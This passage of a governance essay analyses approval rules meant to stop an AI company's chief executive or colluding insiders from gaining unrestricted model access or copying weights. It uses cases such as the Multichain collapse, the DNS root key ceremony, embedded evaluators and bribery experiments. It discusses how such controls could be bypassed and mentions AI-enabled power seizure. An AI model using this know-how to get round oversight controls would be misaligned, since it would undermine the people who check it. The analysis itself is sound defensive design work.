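On 6 July, someone moved about $125 million out of the bridge's wallets. DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations* reports that the company could not identify who did it, though Zhaojun's sister found a record of a login from the Chinese city of Kunming. She then transferred another $220 million to wallets she controlled. The team said she did this to protect the money, and police reportedly detained her on 13 July. Blockworks opens its report by blaming Zhaojun and his sister for the unauthorised withdrawals, but the rest of the report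 does not support this. DL News leaves open whether the police or an intruder took the first $125 million.

Whoever the thief was, the holder of the cloud account could sign without any outsider's help, however many computers the system required for a signature. So could anyone who obtained the login. The sister's transfer of $220 million shows that one relative could do it alone.

Zhaojun also formed a blocking group by himself. After his arrest, the remaining staff had trouble completing a server upgrade and could not reach the operating funds. They could not take down the company's website themselves and had to ask the domain registrar, GoDaddy, to do it.

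A security researcher told DL News that anyone could easily have discovered that the bridge relied on a single cloud account, but nobody had audited how it was set up. He wants future audits to cover the legal entities behind the keys as well as the code. The same advice applies to AI developers, because an executive who can take over the servers could bypass the approval software even if its code has no flaws.

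### Who could serve from outside

At most companies, every employee ultimately answers to the chief executive, apart from a few who report to the board. Approvers whom the executive cannot direct therefore have to come from the board's side or from outside the company. The following ratings are rough judgements:

| Candidate | Independence from the chief executive | Competence to judge a request | Reachability | Own motives |
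|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee or trust | High, if the executive does not choose its members | Low without technical staff of its own | Poor, unless a member is on call | Duties to shareholders or a stated mission |
| Embedded evaluator | Moderate, since the company can end the arrangement | High | Good in working hours | Keeping access and publishing findings |
| Government institute | High | High for testing models, untried for daily approvals | Slow without a staffed rota | The government's priorities |
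| Cloud provider | Moderate, since it wants the company's business | High on computing, low on research | Round the clock | Keeping a large customer, perhaps promoting its own models |
| Customer | Moderate, since the company can pick a friendly one | Low | Poor | A reliable product, perhaps better terms |

A cloud provider could enforce simple conditions, such as refusing to let model weights leave a data centre without a second key. It would be a poor choice if it also hosted the other approvers' keys, because it could then forge their votes. Customers have a strong interest in untampered models, and the operators of the internet's root key rely on volunteer representatives from outside. But customers would struggle to tell a legitimate research request from a pretext, so they might be better suited to checking that a released model matches its stored fingerprint.

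### Tracing who appoints the board

A board can usually dismiss the chief executive, unlike anyone inside the company. Its independence depends on who elects it, so the designer has to trace who appoints whom to the end of the chain. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) described such a chain after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, which leaves public shareholders with almost no control.

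Suppose Anthropic made a board committee one of the approvers under an approval rule. The committee would answer to the board, and the trust would have chosen most of the board's members. In the structure as described, the chief executive, a co-founder, appoints nobody in that chain. The trustees also own no shares that could lose value if the committee refused a request. Most companies could not offer an approver this independent.

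Two links in this chain of accountability would still need checking. The first is the committee, which would be less independent than the full board if most of its members were directors the trust did not elect. The second is the trust's power, which has no end date but can be amended. If the founders' share could carry an amendment without the trustees' consent, the chain would end with the founders.

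The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their 50.1% vote. That control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. If they decided by simple majority, a chief executive would need the votes of three other founders while all seven remained, but only one when three were left, even if no one had changed a rule.

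A board committee would also depend on management for information, and its members may be hard to reach outside working hours. A small technical staff that the committee hires and pays itself would help with both problems.

### What embedded evaluators may do

An embedded evaluator is an outside specialist who works inside a developer with access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

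*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a team of six METR employees uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own results. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions.

An assessment published in November gives some idea of how much these rights achieve in practice. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models free of charge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D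 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and tell readers which of them depended on redacted material.

None of this includes a right to approve. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators who would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models and training. METR can look at what Anthropic does and publish what it finds, but Anthropic can act without METR's consent.

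The rights that OpenAI granted a month later are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, some internal safety tests and related records, under the terms described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI approves the staff, supplies their devices and decides whether they may see more. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

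Transluce has some protection. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing, and it can report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This lets the outsiders bypass the chief executive, provided the committee is independent of the executive and willing to act.

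Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer arrangement, in which six people spent four months at OpenAI and had the right to explain publicly how the conditions limited their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a further restriction that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

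NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A critic told NPR that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

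These agreements let the assessors review and report, but not approve or refuse anything. OpenAI would have to change them considerably before an assessor could serve as an approver. It chooses which individuals may take part, provides their devices and controls much of their information, so an assessor's seat would do badly on most questions in the seat test. METR's staff at Anthropic also work on company equipment. An evaluator who approves requests should therefore keep the key on a device that their own organisation manages.

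Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal may be a good sign, but a firm that the developer could buy is a risky choice for a permanent seat.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be disqualified. He adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

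The social ties make it more likely that a leader could win an evaluator over, but the leader would still have to do so, and the evaluator therefore still counts as an outsider. The power to end an evaluator's contract is a more serious problem. If the evaluator's seat disappears with the contract, the chief executive can remove the need for the evaluator's approval by ending the contract. If the approval rule still requires an outside evaluator's consent, ending the contract locks the model until the company appoints another evaluator. The company would then have to stop the chief executive from choosing the replacement alone.

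Some decisions are also easier for evaluators than others. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. An approver who had to certify that a training run was safe would therefore rely largely on personal judgement. Access to an unrestricted model raises easier questions, such as who wants it, for which test and for how long, and a competent evaluator could probably answer those today.

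### The case against outsiders

Giving more people access to sensitive information creates more ways to lose it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts and had support from Google. It identifies seven security risks in giving outside evaluators access to models. Some involve deliberate attacks, including stealing or tampering with the model. Others are more mundane, such as accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended.

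In *Update on Security at METR*, the evaluator METR (2026) reported that someone stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

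This objection applies more strongly to outside evaluators than to outside approvers. An evaluator may need to inspect the model, but an approver mainly needs to see the request, the relevant logs and enough background to question them. Someone who steals an approver's key also gains only one approval. The requests could still reveal what a company is working on, so outside approvers should view them on a secure system and keep no copies.

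Confidentiality is an even bigger problem if the outsider works for a rival developer. A rival would understand the requests, and the chief executive could not fire its staff. But it would also learn about a competitor's research and could delay it. Competition law restricts agreements that give rivals this kind of information and influence, so both companies could face an investigation or a lawsuit even if they made the agreement for safety reasons.

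Former employees of rivals would pose less of a problem, as long as they had no remaining financial interest. A jointly funded body could also keep its funders from seeing the details of requests, but it would still depend on an agreement between competitors and would need legal advice.

Government institutes avoid that difficulty and have relevant experience. Hurel and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that its US counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with frontier developers. But a government may use its seat for its own purposes.

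Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the US think tank FAI, describe how much leverage the executive branch already has over AI companies. It awards contracts, including 2025 Pentagon agreements with four frontier developers, each worth up to $200 million. It also controls export licences for chips and can bring antitrust cases. Officials may not need to threaten a company that wants a contract, because it may try to please them anyway.

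Dillingham and colleagues argue that executive-branch evaluators have no incentive to test models for hidden loyalty to the executive branch, and that Congress should set up its own evaluator. The same argument applies to approvers. An official at a government institute may be independent of a company's chief executive, but not of a head of government who can dismiss the institute's director. The designer should therefore count the independent approvers again with the head of government as the leader, excluding any company approvers whom that leader could pressure through the chief executive. If the government's seat is the only outside one, this count may be zero.

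Requiring a government institute's consent for every request would also give officials a veto that they could trade for favours. A company could reduce this risk by accepting the outside approval from any one of several bodies, such as an institute, an evaluator or a board committee. But the leader could then approach whichever was easiest to persuade.

Appointing outsiders is not enough by itself. If the fictional developer added three outside approvers to its pool and still accepted any three signatures, its rule would become 3 of 12. Of the 220 possible trios, 20 would still consist entirely of the chief executive's subordinates. The rule would have to require an outsider's consent to stop those trios from granting approval on their own.

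## Estimating how likely insiders are to collude

If an approval rule requires an outsider's consent, the leader has to win someone over, but the number of outsiders does not show how likely the leader is to succeed. A designer needs at least a rough probability to decide whether a third signature is worth the delay. The operators of one of the internet's most important keys have published their target probability of collusion and the assumption behind it.

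### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates website names into the numeric addresses of computers. Software uses digital signatures to check that nobody has altered an entry, and these checks lead back to a single key, the root key-signing key. Someone who could use this key secretly could make false entries look genuine. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the key under the name of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's names.

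IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), now in its eighth edition, sets out who must take part before anyone can use the key. The key sits in a tamper-resistant device that signs data without releasing the key itself. Reaching the device and activating it takes at least seven people:

| Barrier | People needed |
|---|---|
| Entering the safe room | 1 ceremony administrator and 1 internal witness |
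| Reaching the device and the smartcards that activate it | 1 of 2 safe controllers in one group, and 1 of 2 in another |
| Activating the device | 3 of 7 crypto officers |

The administrator runs each signing session, called a key ceremony, from a script. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, the witness makes sure the administrator follows the script, and records any departure from it. A second threshold protects the key's encrypted backups. Five of seven "recovery key share holders" must combine their shares to rebuild the key that decrypts the backups.

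Neither the crypto officers nor the share holders may be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which maintains the list of entries at the top of the system. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a separate group of seven officers for each of two sites, and the members of each group come from seven different countries.

The practice statement gives a target for all these combinations of people. If 5% of the trusted people are dishonest, the probability of finding a group that could collude should be below one in a million.

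The thresholds alone do not meet the target. If each of n people is dishonest with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least k of them are dishonest is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for every j from k to n. C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. When p is 5%, the probability that at least 3 of 7 people are dishonest is 0.38%, or about one in 266, which is more than 3,700 times the target. Even for at least 5 of 7, the probability is six in a million.

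The other roles have to provide the rest of the reduction in risk. The probability that a pair of safe controllers includes at least one dishonest person is 9.75%, and the probability that both pairs do is 0.95%. Multiplying this by the officers' 0.38% gives 36 in a million, so the administrator and the witness have to cut the risk by a further factor of 36 to reach one in a million. If only one person could fill each of these two roles, the probability that both were dishonest would be 0.25%, and the total would be about 0.09 in a million.

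The practice statement does not specify how many people hold these two roles, and conspirators need only one dishonest person from each. With three people in each role, the total is 0.73 in a million, but with four it is 1.2 in a million, which misses the target. Training more administrators so that somebody is always available therefore makes the control slightly weaker.

These calculations assume that each person's dishonesty is independent of everyone else's. That is plausible for seven crypto officers who work for separate organisations in different countries, but less plausible for the internal roles, because PTI does its work with ICANN's staff. If one ICANN executive could direct every administrator, witness and safe controller, those roles would add no protection, and the probability would return to one in 266. The executive would still need three of the seven crypto officers, but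 only because those officers work outside ICANN.

Insiders may also be able to bypass the officers. The officers' smartcards stay in deposit boxes inside PTI's own safe room, and each officer keeps only the physical key to one box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same published PIN for every smartcard, so the PIN wouldn't stop someone who had a card. If the internal staff all obeyed one executive, they could try to force three boxes open.

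This would be hard to hide, because they would leave broken boxes and torn tamper-evident bags, and the facility records entries on video. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) also treats any entry that the access manager has not authorised in advance as an intrusion. But a committee of PTI and ICANN representatives chooses the access manager, so an executive who controlled the committee could have the entry authorised.

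The practice statement gives no evidence for the 5%, but publishing the number was still useful because other people can check it. The same method is a good starting point for an AI company, provided the company replaces the independence assumption.

### Replacing the independence assumption

The figures below apply three rules to the fictional developer's nine approvers: any 3 of 9, any 6 of 9, and one from each of the three teams. Every input is an assumption, because nobody has measured how often approvers at an AI company collude.

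The first scenario uses IANA's assumption that each approver colludes with probability 5%, independently of the others. In the second, the chief executive makes the request, and each of their six subordinates in research and security complies with probability 50%, while the three legal approvers, who are outside that reporting line, stay at 5%. The table gives the probability that each rule fails.

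| Assumption | Any 3 of 9 | Any 6 of 9 | One from each team |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine decide separately at 5% | 0.84% | 0.0001% | 0.29% |
| The leader asks, and the six subordinates decide separately at 50% | 69% | 3.1% | 11% |
| The leader asks, and the six either all comply or all refuse, with equal probability | 50% | 50% | 7.1% |

The 11% is the product of three probabilities. The chance that at least one of the three researchers colludes is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and the chance is the same for security. For the three lawyers, it is 14.3%. Multiplying these gives 10.9%.

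When nobody has authority over the approvers, requiring any 3 of the 9 to approve looks nearly as good as requiring one from each team, since both rules fail less than 1% of the time. But when the leader pressures the approvers, the 3-of-9 rule fails in most cases.

Raising the threshold to 6 of 9 reduces the failure rate to 3.1%, lower than under the rule with one approver from each team. That figure is based on six subordinates deciding independently. In practice they may talk to each other, or they may all read the same convincing cover story. If they all make the same choice, the 6 of 9 rule fails half the time, as the 3 of 9 rule does.

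The rule requiring one approver from each team is much less sensitive to this. It fails only if at least one of the three lawyers colludes, so while each lawyer's probability of colluding stays at 5%, the rule's probability of failure cannot exceed 14.3%, even if all six subordinates always obey. But if the leader wins over the general counsel and each lawyer then complies with probability 50%, the rule fails 67% of the time.

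A company could make a subtler mistake by measuring each person accurately and then combining the rates as if errors were independent. Suppose that one improper request in ten comes from the chief executive and the other nine from people without authority. If each subordinate consents to 50% of the chief executive's improper requests and 5% of the others, the average is 9.5%. Using that average, the company would calculate that a rule requiring 3 of 9 approvals fails 2.9% of the time. The true figure is 7.7%, because subordinates tend to make their errors on the same requests, those from the chief executive. Tests that send approvers false requests from ordinary colleagues would miss this problem, since they would measure only the 5% rate.

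### People who refuse can also report

An approver who refuses to sign could also report the leader's request. If half of those who refuse do so, each subordinate reports with probability 25%, since half refuse and half of those report, and each lawyer reports with probability 47.5%. If the leader asks all nine, the probability that nobody reports is 0.75⁶ × 0.525³, or 2.6%, so at least one person reports 97% of the time.

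Under the 3 of 9 rule, a careful leader could ask only the six subordinates, one at a time, and stop after the third approval. Reporting lowers the chance that this works from 66% to 29%, because the leader must get all three approvals before anyone reports. Under the rule that requires one approver from each team, reporting lowers the chance from 11% to 3.7%. Reporting cuts the risk by more than half under either rule, without adding any approvals for honest requests.

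The assumption that half of refusers report may well be too optimistic, because reporting on a chief executive can end a career. If only one refuser in ten reports, asking all nine leads to a report 46% of the time instead of 97%. Fear of retaliation is also likely to silence everyone at once, so failures to report can be correlated, just as failures to refuse can.

A report may also have no effect. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026) models both problems in a game where an investor may offer a bribe. One version adds a monitor who can pay to report the attempt, but a report has only a 50% chance of leading to a fine. The game also includes a passive player, representing the public, who makes no decisions and loses money when bribery succeeds.

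The same 50% chance that a report is effective can be applied to the fictional developer. If the leader asks all nine people and each report succeeds or fails independently, the chance of at least one effective report is 80%. If all the reports go to one person, who either acts on every report or ignores them all, the chance falls to 49%. Several reports to one unreliable recipient are worth little more than a single report, so a second recipient who answers to somebody else would help.

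### Bribery experiments with two officials

Anti-corruption specialists call the two-person rule the four-eyes principle. If insiders decide independently whether to collude, the rule should greatly reduce bribery. Schikora (2011) tested this in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* with 192 participants in Munich, and found more bribery with the rule than without it.

In the basic game, one participant plays a client and another an official. The client chooses a bribe of up to 12 units, and the experimenter triples it. An official who rejects the bribe keeps only the original amount, and the rest goes to the public. An official who accepts it can either do nothing for the client or deliver a favour, which costs the official 4 units, earns the client 16 and costs the public 24. Payments came out of other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders, so the harm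 to the public was real. The same people played together for ten rounds.

In the four-eyes version, two officials had to reach a joint decision. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they had not agreed after that, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block the corrupt deal.

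With one official, 25% of possible corrupt deals succeeded. With two officials who each received the full tripled bribe, 47% succeeded. When the two had to share the bribe, which is closer to what would happen outside a laboratory, 42% succeeded. If two officials each agreed to 25% of deals independently, both would agree to only about 6% of them.

Schikora attributes the increase to how pairs reason. A selfish official who thinks only of the current round would take the bribe and do nothing in return, but a pair is more likely to notice that delivering the favour keeps the client paying in later rounds. Pairs were much more likely than single officials to cooperate when the bribe was large, and slightly less likely when it was small. In the messages, arguments about profit also seemed to displace arguments about the public.

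This is strong evidence against multiplying individual probabilities, but it does not show that a second approver makes an AI company less safe. Participants earned about €14 on average, did not know who their partners were and read neutral instructions that never mentioned corruption. They risked no punishment beyond the fixed cost of the favour, and neither official could report the other. The ten rounds also gave them a reason to build a profitable relationship, whereas a leader who wants to copy model weights may need to do it only once.

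Other experiments have had more mixed results. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) added a second person on the briber's side. This made no difference in a single round, but it reduced bribes when the participants played repeatedly. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a rule that two people must submit each sensitive request. Such a rule is at least easy to try, though a leader could tell a subordinate to be the second requester.

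There is little reason to expect that forbidding approvers to confer would do much to prevent collusion, even though participants in Schikora's experiment had a minute to talk. *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle* (Horten, 2018), a student seminar paper, compared pairs of bribe-takers who could communicate with pairs who could not, and found no significant effect on the bribe-takers. This evidence is thin, but a ban would also stop honest approvers from discussing a suspicious request, which they have good reasons to do.

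People can find it easier to lie with a partner than alone. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi asked one participant to roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled and reported as well. If the reported numbers matched, each received that many euros. Otherwise, neither received anything. Honest pairs would match one time in six. The pairs reported matches about 80% of the time, compared with about 55% for individuals who rolled both times themselves. When lying benefited only the partner, the rate was lower still.

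An approver who shares the reward for an abuse may be a worse safeguard than one who gains nothing from it. At an AI company, two researchers approving access that their own project depends on could have this problem, even if neither thinks of the benefit as a bribe.

None of these experiments gave one participant the power to promote or dismiss another. They undermine the independence assumption even among equals, but they cannot show whether a subordinate would comply 20% or 90% of the time. A designer should therefore run the calculation with several compliance rates and prefer rules that remain secure at all of them. The rule requiring one approver from each team does better on this test than the two thresholds.

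### Why fraud statistics mislead

Real frauds seem a better source of evidence than laboratory games. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases in which people defrauded their own employers. In its reports from 2018 to 2024, roughly half of the cases involved two or more perpetrators, and the median loss rose with the number of perpetrators. Tips were the most common way frauds were detected, accounting for around four in ten cases, and about half of the tips came from employees.

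The finding about tips supports giving people who refuse to collude a safe way to report. The survey covers only discovered frauds, so the finding about groups does not mean that half of all frauds involve groups, let alone that half of all employees would join one.

The same amount of collusion can produce very different statistics, depending on how often group and solo frauds are caught. Suppose groups commit half of all frauds. If investigators catch 60% of group frauds, because more people can talk, and 30% of solo frauds, two-thirds of the known cases will involve groups. If groups are better at hiding and the two detection rates are reversed, only one-third will.

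The survey also asks investigators about the largest case they have worked on, which favours expensive frauds and may overrepresent collusion if groups can steal more. Losses would be higher in group cases if a control required two signatures for large payments but only one for small ones, because anyone who wanted to steal a large amount would need a partner. The higher losses therefore do not prove that adding a conspirator causes more damage.

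For someone designing approval rules, the biggest gap in fraud records is the lack of data on people who refused to collude. The probability in the calculations above is the share of approvers who would agree if a leader asked them. Fraud records include people who agreed and were caught, but they rarely include employees who refused quietly and never include leaders who did not dare to ask.

A company could collect better data by sending approvers improper test requests, much as many companies already send employees fake phishing emails. To measure the risk of collusion with a leader, it would need to make some requests appear to come from the chief executive, after getting the board's consent. The company would learn how often people wrongly approve requests but little about their personal loyalty, because someone fooled by a false request might still refuse an openly improper one.

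### Making collusion harder to arrange

Economists usually ask what would make collusion a bad bargain for the people involved, instead of estimating how many are dishonest. No court will enforce a corrupt deal, so, as Schikora notes, it depends heavily on trust and on each side returning the other's favours.

A leader can get insiders to collude more easily than an outsider can. An outsider who offers a bribe has to pay it secretly and convince the insider that the money will come, whereas a chief executive can reward a cooperative subordinate with a promotion that looks normal. The subordinate can also expect the chief executive to still be there next year to keep the promise.

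Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) studies how dividing authority can make collusion harder. In their model, a government relies on regulators to discover a company's private information, and the company may pay them to keep quiet. The government has to make honest reporting at least as rewarding as silence. This is expensive when one regulator knows everything, because the company will pay a lot for that regulator's silence. If the information is split between two regulators, and neither knows what the other has found, each has less to sell and the government can keep both honest for less money.

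At the fictional developer, a security approver could check a request against the system logs while a legal approver checked its stated purpose. A leader with a false story would then have to convince two people who might each notice a different problem. This benefit disappears if both approvers share everything they know with a common manager, which is a reason to give them separate reporting lines as well as separate tasks.

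However, approvers with less information are easier to deceive. Dividing the information makes most sense when each approver can fully verify one part of the request. Giving each of them half of the evidence about the same question would be a mistake.

### The penalty needed to deter a coalition

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When One Leak Pays Forever*, worked out how large a penalty must be to deter a coalition. Their main example is a blockchain that encrypts transactions until it has fixed their order. A committee of n members holds the decryption key, and any k of them can decrypt the transactions. Those k members could decrypt early and sell the information to a trader, who would profit by placing trades ahead of other people's.

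If the key remains in use, one sale also lets the trader read every later batch, so the penalty has to cover the value of everything that one leak exposes. Let v_r be what the coalition can earn from access in round r, where a round is a fixed period such as a day, and let δ be the discount factor for later earnings. A coalition that leaks in round t gains the sum of δ^(r − t) × v_r over every round r that the leak exposes. Lin and colleagues prove that a penalty deters the coalition exactly when it is at least as large as this sum for every possible t, since the coalition can choose the most profitable round to leak.

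Their worked example has access worth $50,000 per round and a discount factor of 0.95. The required penalty depends heavily on how long the leaked key works:

| How long one leak remains useful | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| One round | $50,000 |
| Four rounds | $185,494 |
| Forever | $1,000,000 |

If the coalition might escape detection, the designer multiplies the penalty by the probability of detection. A $500,000 fine with a 40% chance of detection counts as $200,000. That is enough to deter a leak that lasts one round, just enough for one that lasts four rounds, and far too little for one that lasts forever. This assumes that the coalition cares only about its average gain.

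A copy of an AI model's weights resembles the leak that lasts forever, because it works for as long as the model is useful and the company cannot take it back. Access through the gate can resemble the leak that lasts one round, if each session expires and a new one requires new approvals. If secret use of the unrestricted model is worth $1 million a month for 24 months, then, ignoring discounting, protecting the weights requires a penalty of $24 million, compared with $1 million for a one-month session.

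Expiry helps only if somebody notices the abuse. Lin and colleagues assume that a leak becomes public and that those responsible lose their role. If the same approvers can renew the session every month undetected and face only one penalty at the end, expiry makes no difference, and the penalty again has to cover all 24 months. Having an independent person read the logs is therefore part of the deterrent.

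Lin and colleagues also show how to divide the penalties among individuals. The penalties for the members of any coalition that could defeat the control must add up to at least the coalition's gain. Under the 3 of 9 rule, a gain of $1 million requires each of the nine approvers to face a penalty of about $333,000, or $3 million in total. Under the rule with one approver from each team, the total is the same, but the company could make each of the three lawyers liable for $1 million and leave the other six approvers with no penalty, because every successful coalition includes a lawyer.

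That flexibility is useful when the leader controls the other six. A chief executive can promise subordinates that the company will not discipline them, and can often keep that promise. But the lawyers could lose their licences to practise, and nobody at the company could prevent it. A penalty deters a leader's coalition only if someone outside the leader's control imposes it. If the company can cancel employees' shares for misconduct, the board committee should decide when to do so.

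The penalty should also be large enough to deter abuse when it is most profitable. A penalty based on the typical profit would deter only ordinary abuse. Lin and colleagues cite data on 196,691 attacks in which traders on the Ethereum blockchain placed their own transactions around someone else's. The median profit was $24.07, but the largest was $20,084.01, more than 800 times as much.

The theory is least reliable for the most serious cases. It treats the coalition as a single player whose members can divide the gains, and it requires an estimate of what those gains are worth. A leader who hoped to use AI to seize political power might value success more than any amount of money, and success might remove the courts and boards that would impose the penalty. No fine would then be large enough to deter the leader. The approvers are in a different position, because they would face the penalties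 if the plan failed and would have only the leader's promise of a reward if it succeeded.

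## Writing the approval rule

Requiring one approver from each team restrains the chief executive far better than the 3 of 9 rule does, even though both rules need three signatures from the same nine people.

### Five forms of rule

In the table below, R, S and L are the numbers of approvals from research, security and legal. Under the fourth rule, one lawyer, A, must always approve. The fifth adds four outside approvers: a government institute, G, and three evaluators, E, who don't answer to the company's managers or to one another. As before, a leader who wins over a manager also wins over the manager's whole team.

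| Rule | Formula | Minimal coalitions | Outsiders needed: chief executive | Outsiders needed: head of research | Outsiders needed: general counsel | Smallest blocking group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | R + S + L ≥ 3 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| One seat per team | R ≥ 1, S ≥ 1 and L ≥ 1 | 27 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weighted votes | R + S + 5L ≥ 7 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Mandatory seat | A = 1 and R + S + L ≥ 3 | 28 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
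| Nested rule | One seat per team, and either G = 1 or E ≥ 2 | 108 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Requiring one seat per team leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of the original 84 trios. It eliminates the three trios that come from a single team and the 54 that take two members from one team and one from another. Against all three leaders, it needs as many outsiders as the 9 of 9 rule did, but only a third as many signatures. However, any one team can block a request if all three members refuse, whereas blocking a request under the 3 of 9 rule takes seven people.

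Weighted voting gives some approvers more votes than others. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret*, a 1979 paper on protecting cryptographic keys, describes a company that requires three votes to sign a cheque. The president has three votes, each vice-president two and every other executive one, so the president can sign alone. Weighting votes by seniority is the wrong choice when the threat comes from senior people.

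A company could give the extra votes to independent approvers instead. In the table, each lawyer has five votes, everyone else has one, and a request needs seven. The six subordinates have only six votes between them, so the chief executive needs a lawyer's votes. But any two lawyers have ten votes and can approve a request by themselves.

No other choice of weights would reproduce the rule of one seat per team. Suppose two panels have no member in common, and each has a researcher, a security approver and a lawyer. Both panels have enough votes to pass, so the six people together have at least twice the required number. If they are regrouped into one panel with both researchers and a security approver, and another with both lawyers and the other security approver, the total is unchanged, so at least one panel still has enough votes. But the rule should reject both, because the first has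 no lawyer and the second has no researcher. *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions* (Benaloh and Leichter, 1990) uses a similar argument to prove that weights cannot express the rule "A with B, or C with D".

A mandatory seat gives one person or body a veto. Several networks built on Ethereum use one. *Security Councils in Practice* (2026), by L2BEAT, which assesses such networks, reports that a software change at Optimism needs approval from ten of the 13 members of its security council and from the foundation behind the network. Celo requires approval from six of eight council members and the company cLabs. These seats let the foundation and cLabs block the council, but they place no added limit on either organization, since each would need the council's approval even without a mandatory seat. A mandatory seat can restrain a chief executive only if it belongs to someone the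 executive does not control.

Requiring a named approver also means that no request can be approved while that person is ill. A milder version of the rule accepts any three approvals as long as one comes from a lawyer. This allows 64 of the 84 possible trios to approve a request, and the lawyers can block one only if all three refuse or are unavailable. Under both versions, the general counsel's three subordinates can still approve a request on their own.

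A nested rule puts conditions inside other conditions, and a designer can work out its strength piece by piece. When conditions are joined by AND, the number of outsiders needed is the sum of the numbers for each condition, provided no approver appears in more than one. When they are joined by OR, it is the smallest of those numbers, because the leader can choose the easiest route. In the last row of the table, the chief executive needs one lawyer and either one institute or two evaluators, so the total is 1 + 1 = 2. Deleting the institute option would raise it to three.

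An approval rule with several routes is only as strong as the easiest one. The Arbitrum network once had two approval routes, both controlled by the same 12 council members. Nine of them could change the software at once, and seven could change it after a delay of 13 days. According to ArbitrumDAO's *Constitutional AIP* (2024), the group of nine was supposed to stop any malicious change by the group of seven. But if seven members agreed on such a change, only five would be left, too few to reach the nine needed to stop it. Holders of the network's tokens voted to raise the lower threshold to nine.

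### A notation for rules

Rules in ordinary language are easy to misread. "Two accountants must take part" could mean exactly two accountants and nobody else, two accountants plus anyone who wants to join, or two or more people who are all accountants. In *Beyond Separation of Duty*, Li and Wang devised an algebra that distinguishes such cases. It can be used to specify how many people a task needs and what attributes they must have. The policies on which Wang and Li timed their program are written in this algebra.

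An expression in the algebra is called a term, and a group of people either satisfies it or does not. The building blocks are named sets of people, such as Legal, and operators that combine them:

| Term | Who satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Legal ⊔ Security | One person who belongs to either team |
| Legal ⊓ ¬{Alice} | One lawyer, who must not be Alice |
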